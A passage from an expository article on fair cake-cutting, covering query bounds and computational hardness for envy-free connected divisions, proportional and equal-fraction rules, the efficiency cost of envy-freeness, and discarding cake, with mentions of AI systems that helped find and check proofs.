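In *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, Psomas (2026) had Claude and ChatGPT generate proofs, and rejected several faster protocols in favour of one whose proof fits in a few pages. According to Psomas, few people in the field understand the original solution, and an early version of it contained an error that was later corrected.

### Efficiency that no finite protocol can guarantee

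These protocols prevent envy but don't guarantee full efficiency. No finite protocol can guarantee full efficiency while giving everyone some of the cake, even when there are only two people and both value every part of it.

Suppose Ann and Ben answer every query as if they valued the cake evenly. After finitely many queries, Ann's share contains a stretch with no marks inside it, and Ben's contains another of the same length. Ann and Ben would have given the same answers if their densities on those stretches had been as follows.

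| | Ann's stretch, left half | Ann's stretch, right half | Ben's stretch, left half | Ben's stretch, right half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's density | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's density | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

Ann and Ben would then both gain by swapping the right halves of their stretches, but the referee has no way to know this.

If parts of the cake can be worthless to some people, even giving everything to Ann doesn't guarantee full efficiency, because her share may contain a hidden stretch that only Ben wants. *How to Cut a Cake Before the Party Ends* (Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia, 2013) uses such stretches to prove that no finite protocol is fully efficient for all piecewise-constant densities. *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Ianovski, 2011) had used a similar argument for two people with piecewise-uniform values.

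The obstacle is that the referee doesn't know people's full valuations. If everyone reports a complete piecewise-constant value density, the referee can use an equal-income market to find an envy-free, fully efficient division.

### Allowing a little envy

With connected pieces, the referee can avoid the limit in Stromquist's theorem by accepting a small amount of envy. A division has envy of at most ε if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) − ε for every two people i and j. If ε is 0.01, nobody values another person's share above their own by more than 1% of the whole cake's value.

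Gale's theorem then holds only approximately. In any other connected division, some new interval lies inside an old one, and whoever gets it gains at most ε, so no other connected division can raise everyone's value by more than ε.

One simple method works for any number of people. Each person marks the cake into K parts they value equally, and the referee assumes that each person's value is spread evenly between neighbouring marks. The resulting estimate for any interval is off by at most 2/K, so a division that is envy-free for the estimated values has true envy of at most 4/K. For an ε of 0.01, K is 400 and each person makes 399 marks.

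The number of marks grows in proportion to 1/ε, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes ten times as many marks. Binary search can use far fewer queries for small groups, because each query can halve the range in which a cut might lie. The number of queries is then polylogarithmic, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of log(1/ε). If ε is a millionth, 1/ε is a million, but its base-2 logarithm is about 20, and the square of that is about 400.

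In November 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki showed that a polylogarithmic number of queries is enough for up to five people, but not for seven or more. The table leaves out constant factors, which may depend on the number of people.

| People | Queries that are enough | Queries that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, with no envy | |
| 3 or 4 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 5 | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 6 | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
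| 7 or more | 1/ε | ε^(−1/3) |

Simina Brânzei and Noam Nisan conjectured that dividing the cake among four people would already require about 1/ε queries, but Alexandros Hollender and Aviad Rubinstein disproved this in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents*.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues independently found an algorithm for five people that uses about log³(1/ε) evaluation queries. It extends their anchor-cut proof for three people. On each side of the anchor, two pieces grow inwards from the ends of that part of the cake, leaving a gap between them. The four pieces have lengths that let any four of the five people share them without envying each other. The pieces grow until one gap closes.

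The right-hand gap is the fifth piece. As in the proof for three people, the anchor slides right until someone likes this piece exactly as much as their favourite alternative and nobody likes it better. Since the right-hand gap isn't empty at that point, the left-hand one must be, so the five pieces make up the whole cake.

Mackenzie and Suzuki instead choose the cuts so that two of the five pieces always have owners who like them best. That leaves three people to share three pieces. To find the right cuts quickly, their search counts how many of the five people prefer each of these three pieces to the other two. It relies on at least one of the pieces being preferred by no more than one person. With six people, each piece could be preferred by two, so this step fails. No one has yet found an efficient method for six people or proved that none exists.

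### A hidden path in the cake

The lower bound for seven people starts from a puzzle about finding the last point on a hidden path. There are N layers of N points each, and the path visits one point in each layer. The first point is known. Testing a point reveals its neighbours on the path, or shows that the path doesn't pass through it.

Following the path from the start takes N − 1 tests. No method can be sure of doing better, because the path might avoid every point tested further ahead. Binary search doesn't help, since finding one point on the path reveals only the points next to it.

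Mackenzie and Suzuki turn each such puzzle into a cake in three steps:

1. They draw two curves in a square, each joining a different pair of opposite corners, so the curves must cross. The routes depend on the hidden path and cross only at a place that identifies its last point.
2. They choose seven densities so that, in any connected division with little enough envy, the positions of two cuts lead to this crossing. This works whoever gets which piece.
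3. They show that the referee could answer any query about the cake by testing only a fixed number of points in the puzzle.

A protocol that used few queries would therefore solve the puzzle in fewer tests than it requires. The curves have about N³ steps, so ε must be about 1/N³ for the division to reveal the last point. N is then about ε^(−1/3), which gives the lower bound in the table. Everyone values every part of these cakes, so the bound holds even if values are assumed to be positive everywhere.

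### When the referee knows every density

A referee who knows everyone's complete density still has to calculate a division. If the densities are piecewise-constant, the referee can split the cake into segments wherever anyone's density changes, then try every choice of segments for the cuts and every order of the people. In each case, the value of every piece changes linearly as the cuts move, so linear programming can find an exact envy-free division or show that the case contains none. Alijani and colleagues pointed out that this takes polynomial time for any fixed number of people, but the number of cases grows very quickly as people are added.

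| People | Segments | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 330 |
| 5 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 10 | 50 | about 4 × 10¹⁶ |

In October 2026, Kawase, Roy and Sanpui showed in *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations* that finding a connected envy-free division is PPAD-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for groups of every size. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, for much the same reason that the walk through rooms and doors in the existence proof must end somewhere. A computer can quickly work out which room comes next, but the walk may pass through exponentially many rooms. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would give fast methods for all the others, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but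 nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Kawase and colleagues start from a game whose approximate equilibria are already known to be hard to find. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and wants 1 if certain other players' numbers add up to less than 1/2, or 0 if they add up to more. In the corresponding cake, each player's number is the position of a particular cut. The densities are chosen so that when those other players' numbers rise, keeping envy low requires moving the player's cut to the left, which lowers the player's number. Any connected division with little enough envy therefore gives an approximate equilibrium of the game. Finding such a division remains hard even if every density takes only two values, one twice the other, and changes at most six times.

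Mackenzie and Suzuki also prove PPAD-completeness for any fixed number of people from 13 up. This is consistent with the polynomial-time method for a fixed number of people because the two results assume different ways of writing down the densities. The polynomial-time method needs a list of all the segments, while in Mackenzie and Suzuki's hard cakes a short program calculates the values. By repeating a simple folding step 100 times, such a program can describe a density with 2¹⁰⁰ segments, far too many to list.

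| How the densities are written | Number of people | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| List of segments | Fixed | Polynomial time, with no envy |
| List of segments | May grow | PPAD-complete |
| Short program | 3 to 5 | Polynomial time, with envy of at most ε |
| Short program | 6 | Open |
| Short program | 7 to 12 | Probably hard |
| Short program | Fixed, 13 or more | PPAD-complete |

AI systems found many of these proofs. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude developed Mackenzie and Suzuki's proofs, and ChatGPT produced the first version of Kawase and colleagues' construction. Lean has checked Mackenzie and Suzuki's query results for four, five, and seven or more people, and the main constructions behind their hardness results. It has not checked their polynomial-time claim for five people.

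### Few claimants and many

For up to five claimants, a referee can use a modest number of queries to make envy as small as anyone is likely to want. If three or four claimants can describe their values as a short list of segments, a computer can find a division with no envy at all.

For seven or more claimants, the lower bound on queries hardly matters at ordinary tolerances. Because of the constants in Mackenzie and Suzuki's proof, its seven-person cakes work only when ε is below a ten-billionth. If 20 people each make 399 marks, the referee has enough information to keep envy within 1% of the cake. Calculating the division is harder, because checking every case is infeasible for 20 people. According to Kawase and colleagues, the best known polynomial-time guarantee for general piecewise-constant densities leaves envy of up to about a quarter of the cake, which is five fair shares for 20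 people.

In larger groups, a bound of ε on envy is useful only if ε is also small compared with a fair share. With 200 people whose densities never exceed 2, cutting the cake into 200 equal lengths keeps envy within 1% without any queries, but 1% is twice a fair share. The hardness result of Kawase and colleagues, however, applies when ε is about 1/n⁴. For 100 people, that is a hundred-millionth of the cake, or a millionth of a fair share. It is still an open question whether a fast method can keep envy within, say, a tenth of a fair share.

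## Connected rules that settle for less fairness or less efficiency

On some cakes, no connected division is both envy-free and efficient among connected divisions. If shares only have to be proportional, and some envy is allowed, a connected division that is efficient in the same sense always exists.

### Fair shares with some envy

Every cake has a proportional connected division that is efficient among connected divisions. We can find one by choosing a division with the largest sum of values among the connected divisions that give each of n people at least 1/n.

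Such a choice is always possible. At least one proportional connected division exists, because "leftmost leaves" produces one. For each order of the people, a connected division is a list of n − 1 cut points between 0 and 1, and the values change continuously as the cuts move. Any limit of proportional divisions is therefore proportional too, so the proportional divisions form a compact set, and a continuous quantity always reaches its maximum on such a set.

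If another connected division were better for somebody and worse for nobody, everyone would still have at least 1/n, so it would be one of the divisions we chose from. But it would have a larger sum, which is impossible.

With three or more people, the argument doesn't work for envy-freeness, because an improvement can create envy, as it did on the cake with the worthless sixth.

### When there is more to share

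Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that a connected rule that is proportional and efficient among connected divisions can also make somebody worse off when the cake grows. Their example gives values as amounts rather than fractions, because a person's total value changes when the cake does.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | New slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
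| Ben | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the new slice, each person values the cake at 8 and must get at least 4. Ann can't get 4 from the right-hand end without taking everything Ben wants, so her piece is on the left. If the cut is inside slice 1 or slice 2, moving it to the boundary between them helps one person without hurting the other. If the cut is further right, Ben gets at most 4. If he gets less than 4, the division isn't proportional, and if he gets exactly 4, the same move would raise him to 8. The cut must therefore be between slices 1 and 2, which gives Ann 6 and Ben 8.

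With the new slice, Ann values the cake at 14 and must get at least 7. If she took the left end, she would need the first three slices, leaving Ben a piece worth only 2 to him. She must therefore get the right end, including all of slice 4. Ben then gets at most 6, at least a quarter less than before, because of a slice he doesn't want.

If people can receive scattered pieces, Ann can add the new slice to slice 1, and Ben keeps his 8. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai report that under the Nash rule with scattered pieces, no one is worse off when the cake grows, and no one who stays is worse off when someone leaves.

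Cut-and-choose can also hurt someone when the cake grows. Suppose Ann values four slices at 1 each, and Ben values them at 1, 1, 3 and 3. Ann cuts in the middle, and Ben takes the piece worth 6 to him. If we add a fifth slice, worth 2 to both, Ann cuts after the third slice, and each piece is worth only 5 to Ben.

The same conflict arises when a person leaves. On the seven-slice cake, a proportional division that is efficient among connected divisions must give Ann the first five slices, worth 7 to her, and Cara the last slice, worth 3 to her. If Ben leaves, Cara's fair share rises to 3.5, so her piece must extend into slice 4. Ann then gets at most 5, although fewer people share the cake.

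### The same fraction for everyone

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai propose giving everyone the same fraction of the cake by their own measure, and making that fraction as large as possible.

For a given order of people, moving knives can find a division that gives each person a piece they value at the same fraction of the whole cake. Everyone starts with a knife at the left end of the cake, and a screen shows a fraction that rises steadily from 0. Each person moves their knife so that the piece between the previous knife and their own is always worth the displayed fraction to them. If a knife reaches a stretch that its owner doesn't value, the display pauses while the knife crosses it, and the people further right move their knives to keep the values of their pieces constant. The procedure stops when the last knife reaches the right end. A referee repeats this for every order and picks the order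 that gives the highest fraction.

No other connected division gives everyone more. If one did, its first piece would have to end further right than the first piece of the equal-fraction division for the same order of people. The second piece would then start further right, so it would also have to end further right, and so on along the cake. The last piece would start further right but still end at 1, so it would lie inside the last piece of the equal-fraction division and couldn't be worth more to its owner.

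The rule therefore gives the worst-off person the highest fraction that any connected division can. A proportional connected division always exists, so this fraction is at least 1/n.

When someone leaves, nobody who stays is worse off. The referee could give the leaver's piece to a neighbour, and everyone would still have at least their old fraction, so the new equal fraction can't be lower.

The rule can still hurt someone when the cake grows. Suppose Ann values four slices at 10, 10, 1 and 1, and Ben values them at 1, 1, 10 and 10. A cut in the middle gives each of them 20 out of 22. Now we add two slices on the right, each worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The only cut that gives equal fractions is after the third slice, where each gets half of the cake by their own valuation. Ann's value rises from 20 to 21, but Ben's falls from 20 to 12.

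For two people, the referee can avoid this by cutting at whichever halving mark is further right, as in the two-person version of the anchor-cut method. Suppose that mark is Ben's, so he gets the right-hand piece and Ann gets the left. If the cake then grows at its right-hand end, neither mark moves left. If Ben's mark is still further right, he gets half of a cake worth at least as much to him, and Ann's new piece contains her old one. If Ann's mark is now further right, Ben gets the left-hand piece, which contains the old left-hand piece that he valued as much as his own. Ann gets the right-hand piece. She values it as much as the new left-hand piece, which contains her old piece, so she doesn't lose either.

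The table compares these rules with two others from the same paper. One gives everyone exactly 1/n and discards the rest. The other equalises amounts, such as profits in dollars, instead of fractions. If the whole cake is worth $1 to Ann and $100 to Ben, it gives Ben at most a hundredth of the cake's value to him.

| Connected rule | Proportional | No connected division is better for everyone | Nobody loses when the cake grows | Nobody who stays loses when someone leaves |
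|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1/n each | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest equal fraction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest equal amount | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut at the right-hand mark | Yes | Yes | Yes | For two people only |

If everyone values every part of the cake, a division that can't be improved for everyone at once is also efficient among connected divisions. The equal-fraction rule is then proportional, efficient and safe when someone leaves. So the conflict on the seven-slice cake, like the one between efficiency and envy-freeness, depends on parts that some people find worthless. Under the same assumption, the right-hand mark rule for two people is proportional, efficient and safe when the cake grows. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai leave open whether any proportional rule for three or more people is safe when the cake grows and never picks a division that could be improved for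 everyone at once.

The equal-fraction rule is also hard to apply to large groups, because the number of orders grows quickly. Aumann, Dombb and Hassidim prove in *Computing Socially-Efficient Cake Divisions* that finding the connected division that is best for the worst-off person is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to apply the rule to groups of every size.

### Equal fractions and envy

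Equal fractions don't prevent envy, as the three-person cake from Brams and colleagues showed. Ann's and Ben's densities are V-shaped, Ann's more steeply, and Cara values the cake evenly. With two cuts, the largest equal fraction is 0.393, but Ann envies Ben because she values his piece at about 0.448.

The envy-free connected division that is best for the worst-off person gives Ann 0.431 and the other two 0.372 each. Preventing envy therefore lowers the smallest share from 0.393 to 0.372.

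With a third cut, Ann can have both ends, which she values most. If Ben and Cara divide the rest at 0.5, the outer cuts must be at about 0.088 and 0.876 for all three to value their own shares equally. Everyone then gets only 0.376, and Cara envies Ben because his piece is longer than hers.

Cuts at about 0.056, 0.444 and 0.831 are better. They give Ben and Cara pieces of the same length, and everyone gets a value of 0.387. Ben's piece is centred on 1/4, where his density and Ann's are both 1, so she values it at 0.387 too. Nobody envies anyone, but all three would be better off with the two-cut division.

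With a fourth cut, Ann can take the two ends, Ben the two stretches next to them, and Cara the middle. Cuts at about 0.114, 0.299, 0.701 and 0.886 give each person a share they value at 0.403. This division is fully efficient, but Ann envies Ben because she values his two pieces at 0.435.

Brams and colleagues proved that no division of this cake, however many cuts it uses, is envy-free, fully efficient and equal in value. One way to see this is to multiply Ann's values by about 0.91 and Ben's by about 1.11, then add up everyone's values. With the right weights, the four-cut division gives every bit of the cake to the person who adds the most to this total, so moving any stretch to someone else lowers it.

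Any other division with equal values therefore has a smaller total, so everyone gets less than 0.403. It can't be fully efficient, because all three people would prefer the four-cut division. So the only fully efficient division with equal values is the four-cut one, in which Ann envies Ben.

If the values can differ, four cuts are enough for the other two goals. The last row of the table uses cuts at about 0.121, 0.272, 0.728 and 0.879.

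| Cuts | Ann | Ben | Cara | Envy-free | Fully efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.393 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.403 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.334 | 0.456 | Yes | Yes |

The envy-free divisions with two cuts are efficient only among connected divisions, although the paper also describes them as fully efficient. Suppose Ann has the interval from 0 to 0.3 and Ben has 0.7 to 1. If Ann gives Ben a sliver next to her cut in exchange for a sliver half as long from the right-hand end of the cake, both gain.

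### What envy-freeness costs in total value

Another way to measure how much value is lost by requiring fairness is to compare the sum of everyone's values in an envy-free connected division with the highest sum any connected division can reach.

Suppose 100 people share a cake made up of ten equal districts. Ten of the people are specialists, who each want a different district and nothing else. The other 90 value the whole cake evenly. Giving each specialist their whole district produces a total value of 10, but the other 90 get nothing.

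In an envy-free division, each of those 90 people must have at least a hundredth of the cake's length, so together they take at least 90% of the cake. That 90% is worth 0.9 to them, and the specialists can get at most 1 from the remaining tenth, so the total is at most 1.9. Cutting the cake into 100 equal pieces and giving each specialist a piece of their own district reaches that total. Envy-freeness reduces the highest total by a factor of about 5.3. Asking only for proportionality wouldn't raise the total, because the 90 people would still need a hundredth of the cake each.

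The factor can't be much larger than this for 100 people. Aumann and Dombb (2010), in *The Efficiency of Fair Division with Connected Pieces*, show that for n people it is never more than about √n/2 + 1. The exact bound, as *Fairly Allocating Contiguous Blocks of Indivisible Items* (2017) states it, is

√n/2 + 1 − n/(4n² − 4n + 2√n),

which is just under 6 when n is 100. It applies to every envy-free connected division, not only the best one.

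The proof works by counting cuts. Suppose we replace an envy-free division with another connected division in which Ann's piece is worth ten times as much to her. She valued each of the old pieces at no more than her own, so her new piece must overlap at least ten of them and contain at least nine of the old cuts. There are only n − 1 old cuts, so only a few people can gain this much. In the example, each of the ten specialists' values rises from 0.1 to 1, and their new pieces together contain 90 of the 99 old cuts.

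A sum can be large even if most people get nothing. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product that the Nash rule maximises, is zero if anyone gets nothing. The loss of efficiency is much smaller by this measure. In *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces*, Arunachaleswaran, Barman and colleagues (2019) prove that every envy-free connected division has at least half the highest possible geometric mean, however many people there are.

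Counting cuts explains this too. If someone's new piece contains c old cuts, it overlaps c + 1 old pieces and is worth at most c + 1 times as much to them as their old piece. These multipliers add up to at most 2n − 1, so their average is less than 2. Their geometric mean can't exceed their average, so the geometric mean of people's values grows by a factor of less than 2.

### Throwing some of the cake away

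Part of this loss comes from having to give out the whole cake. Free disposal, which an earlier section used to discourage lies, can also help honest people. On the cake with a line of candies across the middle, throwing away a little chocolate raised the total value from 1 to almost 1.5.

Arzi and colleagues also give an example with three people. Ben and Cara value the cake evenly, while most of Ann's value lies at the two ends.

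| | First hundredth | From 2/3 to 2/3 + 0.03 | Last hundredth | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0 |

Suppose the referee gives out the whole cake without causing envy. Ben and Cara must then each have at least a third of its length. If either of them had the right-hand piece, Ann would value it at 0.51 or more and envy its owner, so Ann must have it. The left-hand piece is worth at least 0.49 to her, so her own must be worth at least 0.49 and must start no later than 2/3 + 0.02. Ben and Cara share the rest and get at most 0.343 each.

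If the referee instead discards the last hundredth, Ann can take the first hundredth, and Ben and Cara can split the rest equally. Everyone then gets 0.49, and nobody envies anyone.

With more people, the gains can be much larger. Arzi and colleagues construct cakes on which discarding some parts raises the worst-off person's value from at most 1/n to nearly 1/3. On other cakes, discarding multiplies the total value by a factor proportional to √n. Requiring envy-freeness can reduce total value by a factor that grows at the same rate, so discarding can recover much of the loss.

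Discarding parts of the cake can't recover more total value than was lost by requiring envy-freeness. Adding the discarded parts to neighbouring pieces would give a complete connected division with at least the same total, though perhaps with envy. Discarding also can't make everyone better off than in an envy-free division of the whole cake, because each person who gains needs a piece that contains an old cut, and there are only n − 1 of those. Arzi and colleagues leave open how to find which parts of a given cake to discard.

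Discarding cake also makes envy-free connected pieces easier to find. A simple protocol for three people in *Waste Makes Haste* resembles the first part of the Selfridge–Conway protocol:

1. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces she values equally.
2. Ben trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite. If it is worth more than twice as much as the second favourite, he cuts it in half instead.
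3. Cara takes her favourite of the four pieces. Ben goes next and must take a piece that he cut if one is still tied for his favourite, and then Ann takes one of the pieces she cut that Ben left untouched.
4. The referee discards the remaining piece.

Each person gets their favourite of the four pieces, which must be worth at least 1/4 to them. Some choice of who cuts and who trims always gives everyone at least 1/3, so the referee can guarantee that share by working out the result for different choices and using one that achieves it.

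The guarantees are weaker for larger groups. Each person gets at least 1/7 of the cake when there are four people and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ when there are n, which is 1/512 for ten people. A protocol by Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie guarantees at least 1/(3n), or 1/30 for ten people, but the number of queries it needs may grow exponentially with n.

### Dividing the whole cake with limited envy

A referee who must give out the whole cake can limit envy instead of eliminating it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a fast algorithm for any number of people that guarantees each person a piece they value at least nearly half as much as anyone else's.

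At the start, nobody has any cake. Whenever someone values an unassigned interval clearly more than their own piece, the referee slides a knife across it from one end. The first person who values the part behind the knife slightly more than their current piece stops the knife, takes that part, and gives up the old piece. Nobody else envies this person by more than the same small amount, because anyone who did would have stopped the knife earlier.

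Each round raises somebody's value by a fixed step, so the process must end. When it does, nobody values another person's piece or an unassigned interval much more than their own. The referee then joins each unassigned interval to a neighbouring piece.

If two unassigned intervals joined the same piece, someone could value the result at about three times their own piece. The algorithm avoids this by sometimes sliding the knife from the right, which leaves at most n unassigned intervals. It then needs to add at most one of them to each piece, so nobody values another piece at much more than twice their own. With ten people and a step of 0.001, the factor is at most 2.09, and the algorithm takes at most 10,000 rounds.

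The assigned pieces and unassigned intervals make up the whole cake and number at most 2n, so everyone gets at least about 1/(2n), half a fair share. If the referee discarded the unassigned intervals instead, everyone would still have that much, with almost no envy.

A limit on the ratio still allows large differences, because someone who values their own piece at a quarter of the cake may value another person's at half. Barman and Kulkarni (2022) also limit the difference in *Approximation Algorithms for Envy-Free Cake Division with Connected Pieces*. Their algorithm can ensure that nobody values another piece above their own by more than 0.251 of the cake, and that everyone considers their own piece worth at least 0.499 times any other. An earlier fast algorithm by Goldberg and colleagues allowed a difference of 1/3 and could leave some people with no cake.

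The improvement comes from looking for intervals that are worth at least 1/4 to someone, with the cake on each side worth at most 1/2 to that person. If Ann gets such an interval, she can't envy anyone by more than 1/4, however the rest is divided, because every other piece lies entirely on one side of hers and so is worth at most 1/2 to her. The algorithm therefore treats these intervals as if they were worth the whole cake to her.

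In large groups, a difference of a quarter of the cake equals many fair shares, so the limit on the ratio is usually more useful. But envy can be much smaller if many people have the same tastes. Barman and Kulkarni show that when n people have at most εn − 1 different densities among them, a fast algorithm can keep envy within ε. With 1,000 people and nine different densities, for example, nobody would value another person's piece at more than 1% of the cake above their own.
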